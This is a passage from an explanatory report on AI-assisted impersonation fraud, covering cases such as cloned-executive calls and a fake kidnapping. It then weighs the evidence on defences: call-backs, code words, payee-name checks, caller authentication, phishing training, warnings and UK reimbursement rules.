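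The impostors found it harder to keep the money than to obtain it. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. A Chinese bank returned €40 million at once, according to Il Post, and investigators recovered more from a bank in Portugal. Reuters puts the total recovered at roughly €53 million and the amount still missing at €36 million, which leaves about €6 million unaccounted for. The missing money passed through a chain of foreign accounts and ended up in cryptocurrency. The impostors therefore lost more than half of what they had taken at the stage that Herley identified.

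### A cloned executive and a lawyer with a script

On 5 November 2026, US prosecutors announced charges over the alleged $129 million fraud that combined fake chief executives with fake lawyers. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), the defendants allegedly often started by emailing a company's accounting staff in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential transaction. The staff then had a call with an AI imitation of the executive, after which the supposed lawyer gave them the payment instructions.

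Prosecutors say one defendant usually played British lawyers himself, using a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", so impersonating the lawyers did not require AI. The alleged victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California, a bank in Rhode Island and a pet food company in Florida. The three defendants are in custody in Europe awaiting extradition, according to ABC News.

If the allegations are true, authority was probably the main cue. Many accounting employees would have heard their chief executive only in company meetings or videos, so a plausible voice was enough to make the title in the email believable, even if they didn't know it well. The Fideuram chairman, by contrast, thought he recognised someone he knew.

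Both cases involved organisations with a lot of money, which were worth an impostor's time long before AI, so neither shows personalisation reaching ordinary people. The defendants allegedly targeted thousands of companies. If that means at least 2,000, they took an average of up to about $65,000 per company approached, enough to pay for weeks of research by hand. In these frauds, AI mattered less for saving labour than for letting an impostor sound like a particular person, which few criminals could otherwise do, however much they spent.

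Even that ability isn't necessary for fraud on this scale. In April 2026 an Ohio jury convicted three people over an email-hacking scheme that took about $215 million from more than 1,000 victims, according to WCBM's *Federal Jury Convicts Three in $215 Million Email Fraud Scheme* (2026). A message from a hacked account comes from an address the recipient already trusts, so the impostor may not need to speak to the victim.

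## Which verification routines have stopped impostors?

A good verification routine can catch impostors whom closer scrutiny would miss, because its result does not depend on how convincing the contact is. Reading a message from a hacked account more carefully doesn't help, because the address is genuine. Fideuram's chairman would have gained little by listening more carefully, since the lawyer's voice sounded right.

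Ruth's choice of check affects p, the chance in Fearon's formula that an impostor survives the check. If she listens for signs of a fake voice, p rises whenever voice clones improve. If she hangs up and dials Owen's number, p is the chance that the impostor can answer Owen's phone, which a better clone doesn't increase.

Each routine proves something different, so each can fail in its own way.

| Routine | What passing it proves | How it can fail |
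|---|---|---|
| Test key, code word or personal question | The person knows a secret | The impostor has learned the secret |
| Call-back | The person controls a phone or account already known to be theirs | The impostor has taken over the phone or account |
| Two-person approval | A second person agrees to the payment | The second person relies on the first |
| Payee-name check | The account is in the name that the payer typed | The impostor explains a mismatch away |
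| Caller authentication | A phone company vouches for the caller's right to the number | The phone company has not checked |

Security advisers recommend many verification routines, but most of the evidence on whether they work comes from single cases, and controlled trials are rare. The best data are on payee-name checks and caller authentication, which banks and phone companies run automatically.

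### How banks and armies checked

Nineteenth-century banks received payment orders by telegram. A telegram has no voice or handwriting, so a forged one looks like any other. Banks therefore added secret test words to their orders. Bellovin's *Financial Cryptography in the Telegraph Era* dates the practice to the 1870s and lists employees and poorly paid telegraph operators among the threats. The word changed over time, so an operator who copied one could not simply reuse it.

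A test word could show who had sent an order, but not whether anyone had altered it. Bellovin's *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension* describes an 1882 codebook by Frank Miller, a Californian banker, in which the test words had no real link to the message, so someone could have changed the amount without changing the word.

Test keys closed this gap because the sender calculated them from the payment itself. In a simplified example, two banks share a secret table that gives 417 for $50,000, 62 for 12 March and 9 for the recipient's city. The sender adds these up and includes 488 in the telegram, and the receiving clerk repeats the sum. If someone has changed the amount to $90,000, the clerk gets a different total and refuses to pay. Test keys remained in use after the telegraph, and IBM included a test-key function for telex messages in its messaging software.

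Armies use the same idea when a sentry calls out a challenge and expects the day's reply. Over the radio, one soldier can choose an entry from a printed table and have the other read out the matching answer. *A survey of information authentication* (Simmons, 1988) illustrates the same general principles with an early telegraph code, a US military protocol and electronic transfers in the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

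These routines probably lasted because people applied them to everyone. A clerk did not have to decide which telegrams looked suspicious, and a colonel had no reason to take a sentry's challenge personally. Test words also added little work, because clerks already looked up telegrams in codebooks to save on charges. According to Bellovin, First World War censorship rules also made an exception for test words from registered, trusted organisations. This history shows that people can keep such a routine going for decades, but not how many forged orders it stopped.

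### Calling back on a known number

Spoofing changes the number displayed on an incoming call but does not affect where an outgoing call goes. Ruth would therefore reach Owen's phone as long as she called the number in the staff directory, rather than ringing back the number on her screen as some of the Arizona State staff did.

Call-backs have exposed several large frauds, though usually too late. The victims of the staged meetings at Arup and in Singapore checked only after they had paid. Such cases probably make call-backs look less useful than they are, because when a call-back stops a fraud in time, there is no loss to report. A fair test would be to send mock requests to change bank details to firms with and without a call-back rule, and count how many agree.

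A call-back fails if the impostor controls the channel, as when the target replies to a hacked email account or calls through a hijacked messaging account. Staff who receive a request by email should therefore check it by phone. Phone numbers are safer, but an impostor may persuade a phone company to move someone's number to another device. The Hewlett-Packard affair showed how little proof of identity phone companies once required.

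The number on file may also be wrong. An impostor who has broken into a supplier's email could announce a new phone number weeks before announcing a new bank account. A firm needs to check changes to contact details as strictly as changes to bank details, by calling the old number.

Sometimes the real person doesn't answer. Owen may be on the school roof when Ruth calls, with the supposed deadline half an hour away. Unless the rule requires her to hold the payment until she reaches him, the deadline will tempt her to skip the check.

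A call-back also has to reach the right person. At Fideuram, a call-back from the finance staff would only have reached the chairman, who had been deceived. The chairman himself needed to call the lawyer or Intesa's chief executive.

### Getting a second person to approve

Under two-person approval, a payment leaves the firm only after a second authorised person has agreed to it. In Ruth's call, the caller simply said that the finance director had approved the payment. The rule would have required the real director to log in and approve it.

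The extra approval helps only if the director judges the payment independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ruth and the director would each miss this fraud 30% of the time. If they judge it separately, both miss it 9% of the time. If the director trusts Ruth's judgment in half of all cases, both miss it almost 20% of the time. If the director always trusts her, the figure is 30%, the same as if Ruth had worked alone. The director can avoid this by checking something Ruth has not, for example by phoning the supplier, instead of rereading her paperwork.

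Two-person approval can become a formality. At Fideuram, at least two senior people handled the payments, but the finance director seems to have acted on the chairman's word. It is hard to establish how often two-person approval stops fraud, since firms have little reason to publicise a payment that a colleague refused.

### A question about a book

In 2024 a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the caller imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and wanted help with a confidential, urgent transaction. The executive noticed slight oddities in the voice. Fortune (2024) reports that he said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," and that the caller hung up when asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier.

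The question worked, but the executive asked it only because he already had doubts. A better clone might not have raised any. To make this a verification routine, he would have to ask such a question before every unusual payment, even when the voice sounds perfect.

He chose his question well. The recommendation was recent and too trivial for anyone to publish, so an impostor was unlikely to find it online. Miller's 1882 codebook instead confirmed identity with a mother's maiden name, a fact that never changes and often appears in public records. Once an impostor learns a fact like that, it is permanently useless as a check.

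People can easily overestimate how private a shared memory is. The Indiana students could not work out how researchers knew who their friends were, although the students had published that information themselves. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, anyone with access to his mailbox could have found the title. A current AI model could search years of messages while the impostor kept talking.

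The real person may also fail the test. The book's full title in English has 14 words, and Vigna might well have forgotten most of them. A wrong answer is therefore a reason to hang up and call back, but it does not prove that the caller is an impostor.

### A word the family agreed on

A code word means that nobody has to think of a good question in the middle of a crisis. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, which promotes online safety, recommends one for families and other groups. Participants in the small study that staged scam calls with relatives' cloned voices saw a code word as the only immediate defence.

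*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes the California case in which a mother wired $5,400. One morning in May, Deborah Del Mastro got a call from an unknown number. A man said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. He asked whether anyone was with Del Mastro and ordered her not to speak. She followed his instructions for five hours, wiring money to Mexico from several places. She phoned her daughter only after failing to find her at the grocery store where the man had promised to release her. The daughter had been at work the whole time.

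Kimberly Hyun, who has researched similar voices, told Arshad that relatives should agree on a code word. A code word might have helped Del Mastro, but only indirectly, because she seems to have heard a recording, which could not have answered her. She would have had to demand the word from the man. A real kidnapper could get it from a hostage but might also refuse, so she would have been left unsure if he didn't give it. Phoning her daughter settled the question at once and could have done so five hours earlier. A second person in the house could have made that call while she kept the man talking, which may be why he asked if she was alone.

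A code word only helps if someone asks for it. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* reports that Jennifer DeStefano, whom a caller had convinced that her 15-year-old daughter had been kidnapped, asked a US Senate subcommittee how often anyone stops a desperate relative to check their identity. Her own answer was "more than likely, never". Practice may help, and The Spokesman-Review's *Should you have a family ‘safe word’ against AI voice-spoofing scams?* describes a security executive, Dan Woods, who has rehearsed a code word with his daughters. It is unclear how many families have a code word or would remember to ask for it while frightened.

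Family code words also leak more easily than the banks' test words, because most families presumably keep the same one for years. A frightened parent might blurt out the word, or someone might post it in a group chat that an impostor can read. The person asking for help should be the one to say it, and the family should replace it after each use. Someone in real trouble may forget the word, so families still need to call back when the answer is wrong.

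### Does the name match the account?

When someone in the UK sets up a new payee, their bank compares the name they typed with the name on the account and reports a match, a close match or no match. If Ruth had entered the supplier's name with the impostor's account number, this check would probably have warned her, however much the caller sounded like Owen.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce the check, and it was widely available by July 2020. The regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) reports that accidental payments to the wrong account fell as a share of all payments. However, the frauds that the check could prevent, such as fake invoices and calls from supposed bank staff, kept rising throughout 2020.

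The regulator believes that they would have risen further without the check, and where the money went supports this. In the last quarter of 2020, banks that offered the check received fewer of these fraudulent payments than in the previous quarter, while other payment firms received more. The firms without it came to receive more of the payments than the six big groups, despite having a much smaller share of the market. Criminals had evidently moved to accounts whose names nobody could check, as the consumer organisation Which? had repeatedly warned they would. The check therefore hindered criminals, but this doesn't show that fewer people lost money.

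The figures look better for cases like Ruth's. According to industry data that the regulator cites, the number of frauds of the relevant types rose 62% from 2019 to 2020, but losses fell 9%, apparently because invoice fraud against businesses declined. The pandemic also disrupted business in 2020, so the check may not have caused the decline.

Later figures do not isolate its effect either. UK losses fell by about 21% after banks had to start reimbursing victims in October 2024, according to Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*. Take Five to Stop Fraud (2025), itself an education campaign, attributes a 16% fall in impersonation cases in the first half of 2025 partly to such campaigns.

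The check now covers more than 99% of UK payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, so criminals have few unchecked UK accounts left to switch to. It does not cover cryptocurrency or transfers to foreign accounts like those in the Fideuram fraud.

Customers can also ignore the warning, which is a harder problem. Some impostors told victims that a mismatch was normal because the bank had just opened a "safe" account for them. Others persuaded victims to pay money mules whose accounts matched the name given. How convincing the impostor is doesn't affect the name check, but it does affect how the customer reacts to it.

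A bank can reduce that risk by holding a suspicious payment instead of only showing a warning. Customers might tolerate this, since 83% of UK adults in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) said they would accept slight delays to keep their payments secure. But people may be less patient when a real payment is late, and a victim who trusts the impostor may wait out the hold.

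### Can a phone company vouch for a number?

In the United States, the phone company that puts a call onto the network is supposed to attach a digital signature, which the recipient's phone company can check. *Enhancing STIR-SHAKEN to Combat Illegal Robocalls* (2026), a draft proposal by the Federal Communications Commission, the US phone regulator, explains that the first company includes a grade of A, B or C with each signature. An A means the company claims to know who its customer is and that the customer has the right to use the number.

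The system works only on internet-based phone networks, so a call loses its signature if any part of its route uses older equipment. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, from the software company TransNexus, reports that only 44.4% of calls reaching the company's customers still had a signature. The share had reached a new high by the following summer, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), but the company still considered it far too low.

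The share of calls that are signed also varies greatly between phone companies. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026) reports that 85% of traffic between the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. As long as so many legitimate calls arrive unsigned, a missing signature is little reason to suspect a particular call.

An A, the top grade, is not reliable evidence of honesty either. TransNexus ranked phone companies by the share of their signed calls that were robocalls. In December 2025, the ten with the highest shares gave an A to 88.1% of the calls they signed, compared with roughly 70% of signed calls overall.

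Some phone companies give calls an A, the highest caller ID rating, without checking whether the customer has any right to the number, according to the FCC (2026). In January 2024, one of them, Lingo Telecom, relied on little more than a general promise from its customer when it gave an A to spoofed calls that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice.

The problem may be concentrated enough to tackle. In an analysis that the FCC cites, 45 phone companies accounted for 90% of the problem calls, while nearly 11,000 were registered in the FCC's database. The FCC has proposed requiring phone companies to check their customers and other phone companies more strictly, and to block calls that arrive unsigned.

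It is hard to tell whether the system has reduced fraud so far. The FCC received 906,622 informal complaints under its robocall rules from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. But people may have stopped bothering to complain, and robocalls don't include calls that an impostor makes personally, such as to a single accounts clerk.

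Even perfect authentication would prove only that the caller is authorized to use the number. It could stop a stranger from showing Ruth the firm's switchboard number, but the stranger could still rent a number legitimately, get an A rating for it, and tell her in Owen's voice that he had borrowed a phone.

### Asking the boss for proof

Employees may be willing to check on a supplier but afraid to check on a superior. Even the Ferrari executive apologized before questioning the caller. A junior employee might not have asked at all, just as nearly all of Hofling's nurses accepted the unknown doctor's order.

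Impostors increase this pressure by demanding secrecy, as they did in the Ferrari and Singapore cases. An employee who takes this demand seriously may feel that calling back would be disobedient as well as rude.

Senior managers can make the check less awkward by telling staff in advance to call them back before any unusual payment, however urgent or secret it seems. Employees who call back are then following the manager's own instructions, and a caller who asks them to skip the check gives them a reason to be suspicious and hang up. This remedy is plausible but unproven.

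## Have training, warnings and new norms reduced fraud?

Even if Ruth's firm told her to call back before changing any bank details, she would still have to remember to do it with a deadline approaching. Employers and banks try to prepare people with training and warnings, and some institutions publish lists of things they will never ask for. Trials of training have mostly been disappointing, and warnings tend to become less effective over time. Published rules have been tested much less, though there are reasons to expect them to work better.

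### Does phishing training work?

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this at UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. They randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one fake email a month for eight months. In one group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, they got a lesson. It was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for.

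Across the ten emails in the trial, the click rate averaged 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the untrained group. The subject of the email mattered far more, as these five examples show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, average of the training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
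| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Switching from the password email to the vacation email would raise an impostor's success rate by about 29 percentage points, many times the reduction from training.

The average probably understates how much a lesson helped the people who saw one. Only staff who clicked got a lesson, and fewer than 10% clicked in the first month, so for most of the trial, most people in the training groups had not seen one. If all the benefit went to people who had seen a lesson, their benefit was several times the average. But the hospital has to worry about all its staff, and 56% of them clicked at least once in eight months.

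More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who had completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who had been shown one without finishing it. That may only be because careful people are more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself probably helped, because people who finished a page of advice did no better afterwards. However, finishing the page took only one click, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question, so finishing the exercise is a better sign that someone is careful.

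The hospital's compulsory annual security course did not seem to help either. Staff who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date.

Training did even worse in an earlier trial, in which Lain and colleagues (2022) followed 14,000 employees of a large organisation for 15 months. Employees who got training after clicking failed more of the tests than those who got none. Ho and colleagues also describe a smaller follow-up by Lain's team in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for future failures. Most of the benefit may have come from reminding people that phishing exists.

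*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that fake emails with immediate feedback cut susceptibility by 52% within six to eight months. This finding is based largely on a downward trend over the year, which is hard to interpret because changing only an email's subject could raise the click rate more than tenfold at the hospital.

### Why learning the signs may not carry over

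Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 rounds of fake phishing that a large research university sent to 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap arose because some employees are generally more likely to click. But clicking once and seeing the lesson that followed seemed to raise the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

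This effect was larger when the next email used similar cues, though it should have been smaller if the lesson had taught people to recognise them. Lessons that marked the warning signs in the email made matters slightly worse, while lessons that discussed emotions and mental shortcuts, or urged people to report suspicious messages, largely removed the effect. Each email had its own lesson, however, so the comparison between lessons rests on only 17 examples. Everyone who clicked also saw a lesson, so it is impossible to tell whether the lesson or the click was responsible.

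Bad spelling and generic greetings are especially poor warning signs to teach now, because AI removes them with almost no effort. Someone who has learned that fraudulent emails contain mistakes may trust a flawless one more than an untrained person would. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues tested their raters' knowledge of phishing and found that those who saw AI emails based on Instagram posts knew about as much as those who saw real phishing emails, but were far less suspicious. Knowledge of phishing therefore did not seem to explain how people judged the AI emails.

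Some frauds may have no warning signs. In a survey described in *In their own words*, 78% of 393 fraud victims had noticed nothing that might indicate a fraud, even in hindsight. That figure leaves out people who noticed something and escaped, and many of the victims had fallen for purchase fraud, where there may be little to notice before the goods fail to arrive.

Francia and colleagues argue that training should focus on verification and reporting, and should teach people that correct personal details do not prove a message genuine. They did not test this, but they propose a trial comparing training tailored to people's roles with generic training. No published trial seems to have tested tailored training against AI-personalised emails. The hospital's results give little reason to expect tailoring to help, since lessons about the particular email worked no better overall than general ones.

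### How long does a warning last?

Warnings about specific frauds have done better, at least for a few weeks. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes a trial by Scheibe and colleagues (2014) involving 895 people whom US postal inspectors had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers phoned them, warned some about the fraud the researchers would later imitate, warned others about a different fraud, and asked the rest about television.

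Two or four weeks later, another caller told each person that they qualified for a federal grant and that, for $279, a company would help them apply. According to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, the caller asked them only to accept a package containing information and an invoice. Both warnings made people less likely to accept without reservation. The warning about the same fraud also produced more outright refusals, but its effect appeared only at two weeks. The warning about a different fraud still worked at four weeks, but it tended to make people accept sceptically rather than refuse, and a real fraudster could still exploit someone who takes the package.

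Planning how to respond to a scam may help people more than being frightened of one. *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), from the FTC's Scams Against Older Adults Advisory Group, describes an earlier trial in which people who had planned how to end a telemarketing call were less responsive to a later mock pitch. Telling people to picture someone in a black ski mask at the door asking for money did not help.

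Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, measured how quickly the effect of a lesson about fraud fades. They randomly assigned almost 2,000 US adults to a three-minute video, the same material as text, or no lesson. The lesson covered five techniques fraudsters use, including posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people had already invested, and creating urgency. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in fraudulent and genuine offers.

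| Lesson | Fraudulent offers, straight away | Genuine offer, straight away | Fraudulent offers, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Both, three months apart | – | – | 5.2 |

The lesson at first reduced interest in the fraudulent offers by about 40%. Some of that may be because people who have just watched a video about fraud can guess why someone is showing them investments. Six months later the effect had disappeared, except among people who had received a reminder after three months, whose interest was 9.5% lower than that of people with no lesson. Almost all the benefit went to people with better financial knowledge or higher scores on cognitive tests. Nobody had real money at stake, and every group was still more interested in the fraudulent offers than in the genuine ones.

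People who remember a warning at home may still not think of it during a fraud. In *Effective forewarning requires central route processing*, Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues (2020) gave some of their 162 participants in Japan a questionnaire with an invented warning that white letters on a black background make people gullible. All the participants then read an advertisement for bottled water printed that way. Careful readers who had seen the warning thought the advertisement more manipulative than those who hadn't, but the warning made almost no difference among people who were doing sums as they read. Distraction had a similar effect on Jacoby's students, who forgot where they had read a name.

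Daiku and colleagues also cite a Japanese police survey in which 71% of fraud victims already knew about the method used on them, and 67% had not considered at the time that it might be fraud. Knowing about the method may still help, since an even larger share of the people who escaped may have known about it. In the US and Canadian survey by DeLiema and colleagues, people who had heard of a fraud beforehand were much less likely to lose money to it.

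### Can an alert during the call help?

An alert during a call removes the need to remember an earlier warning. *ScriptMind* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested such alerts with 98 people who heard and read a simulated call from a fake prosecutor. One group got no alerts, and another got a single alert when the caller asked for financial information. At each stage of the call, the third group got an AI prediction of what the caller would say next. A correct prediction gives the listener evidence that the caller is following a script. The researchers trained a small language model on 571 real Korean fraud calls to make these predictions.

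When the caller asked for financial information, average suspicion was 6.3 with the AI predictions, 6.0 with the single alert and 5.2 with no alert. At the final stage, when the caller announced a summons, the figures were 5.7, 5.6 and 4.4. The scores for the AI and the single alert were almost the same at these two stages, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the AI outperformed the single alert. They found no significant overall difference between one alert and none, but with only about 33 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

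Everyone in the experiment knew that the caller might be a fraudster, so it can't show whether an alert would make an unsuspecting person doubt a caller they trust. Impostors can also coach their targets to ignore warnings. The FTC's advisory group cites interviews with people who had paid fraudsters in gift cards. They had seen the warning signs in the shops, but the fraudsters had told them to disregard the signs.

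In all three groups, suspicion fell while the caller explained the supposed case and rose sharply when the caller asked about money. Like the Irvine students who protected their Social Security numbers, these listeners reacted more to the request than to the person making it.

### When the request itself is the warning sign

A public rule can strengthen that reaction. Suppose a bank tells all its customers that it will never ask them to move money to a "safe" account. A customer who gets such a call then doesn't need to judge whether the caller really works for the bank. Without the rule, a familiar number or a few private details could convince the customer that the caller is genuine.

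How strongly a request suggests that a caller is an impostor depends on how much more often impostors make it than genuine callers do, and a better voice clone doesn't change that ratio. If, say, impostors ask customers to move money in half of their calls and real bank staff ask in one call in ten, the request multiplies the odds that the caller is an impostor by five. If real staff ask in only one call in 10,000, it multiplies the odds by 5,000.

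The rule therefore has to forbid something that impostors need and the institution can do without. Ruth's firm can announce that it never accepts new bank details in an incoming call, though it can't promise that its suppliers will never change banks. A bank makes its own rule useless if it tells customers never to read out a security code and then phones them to ask for one.

There is some indirect evidence that such rules work once people know them well. Some of the Arizona State staff who dismissed the fake tax call cited such a rule as their reason, although they may simply have recognised a well-known fraud.

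Jensen and colleagues directly tested a bank's fraud warning and found no significant effect. In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent the warning through its online banking system, mainly to customers over 40. It told them to hang up on anyone who asked for personal information, such as the code to their national login, and then phone the bank. The researchers compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers over the six months before and after the message. Most of the frauds were phone calls of the kind it described. Many customers may never have read the message, and with so few victims the study could have missed a modest benefit.

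An anti-fraud expert at the bank told the researchers there was "something weird" about a bank warning people not to trust callers from banks. A rule to refuse certain requests partly avoids this problem, because customers can follow it even if they believe the caller works for the bank.

People who have been warned about fraud may still not refuse a friendly person. In a study that the FTC's advisory group cites, a researcher in a shopping area asked people to fill out a questionnaire that requested personal information. Some questionnaires had a warning at the top of every page never to share personal data or bank information. People who saw the warning were not significantly less likely to write down their bank account number.

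The advisory group recommends stating what is true, for example that the government will never tell anyone to buy gift cards. Repeating a fraudster's claim to deny it can backfire, because older people in one study came to remember repeated false claims as true. This resembles the illusory truth effect.

The "Never Ever" campaign, which the FTC led with other US agencies from 15 to 26 June 2026, took this approach on a national scale. With partners including the American Bankers Association, Google and Microsoft, it publicised things that government and businesses will never do and directed people to a website with advice on spotting impostors. The FTC, for example, says it will never demand money, make threats, tell people to transfer money or promise a prize. Americans reported losing about $1.9 billion to business and government impostors in 2025, so even a small effect would be valuable.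 It is too early to tell whether the campaign had any effect, but Burke's results suggest that the organisers would need to repeat it within a few months.

### What happens when banks have to pay?

The UK has tried changing banks' incentives instead of customers' habits. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost, so a firm that hosts a money mule's account now has to pay part of the reimbursement.

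Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, examined the policies' first year. Losses to APP scams were running £73 million a year (21%) below their 2023 level. Fraudulent payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000, and the share of losses that firms reimbursed rose from 54% to 65%. Firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration.

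Losses fell most at the firms that previously had the most fraud, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the policy helped. That is plausible, but firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve afterwards anyway. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Some fraudsters may have switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. Victims of long-running frauds such as romance-baiting may not yet have realised they were defrauded, so the first-year figures cannot show whether those frauds declined.

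PSR (2026) data show no sign so far that people have become careless because they expect to get their money back, which was one worry about the reimbursement policy. In the 18 months to March 2026, firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care. That rate partly reflects how strictly firms judge their customers, but Frontier Economics cites a survey in which only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so the policy can't have made many people careless. Over the same period, victims got back 88% of the money in claims that qualified. Frontier Economics' figure of 65% is lower because it also counts losses that the policy excludes.

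Banks can delay suspicious payments, which should work best against scams that rely on urgency, because the false deadline passes and the customer has time to talk to somebody. Delays should do less against romance-baiting, whose victims have often trusted the impostor for months. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls had made some payments more awkward, but there was limited evidence of wider harm. Its estimate of the fall in fraud covers all the firms' measures together, so the effect of delays alone is unknown.

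### Who pays for extra suspicion?

Fraud alerts can be wrong far more often than right, even when the software is accurate. In tests, Kim and colleagues' best model wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless excerpts. If one call in 1,000 were fraudulent and the 2% error rate applied to whole calls, the software would raise about 20 false alarms for every fraud it caught. People who see many false alarms soon stop paying attention to the alerts.

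Wariness of fraud can also put people off genuine calls and offers. *Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research* reports that fear of scams made older people reluctant to take part in real studies. The researchers left voicemails explaining who they were and told people when to expect a call, but this helped only to a limited extent. An impostor could do the same, so an announced call may feel safer than it is. Burke's lesson also made people slightly less interested in a genuine investment at first. Six months later, those who had received a reminder were still warier of fraudulent offers but no longer significantly warier of genuine ones.

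Training can shift blame onto victims by suggesting that a careful person would have noticed the scam. Ho and colleagues report that their institution tells staff to "Be a Human Firewall", yet more than half of its hospital employees clicked on a phishing link within eight months. In a survey cited by the FTC's advisory group, 83% of 2,000 adults thought they were less likely than other people to be scammed. A warning can also cost a victim money. Under UK rules, customers are expected to pay attention to relevant warnings, and firms can reject claims from those who were not careful enough.

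Checking someone's identity can also seem like an accusation. The usual reply is that people aren't insulted by a rule that applies to everyone. They don't take offence when a pharmacist asks for their address before handing over a prescription, because the pharmacist asks everybody. If Ruth never changes bank details during an incoming call, the real Owen has no reason to feel that she distrusts him. Such a rule still takes time and delays some suppliers' payments, so a firm should apply it only to requests where a mistake would be expensive.
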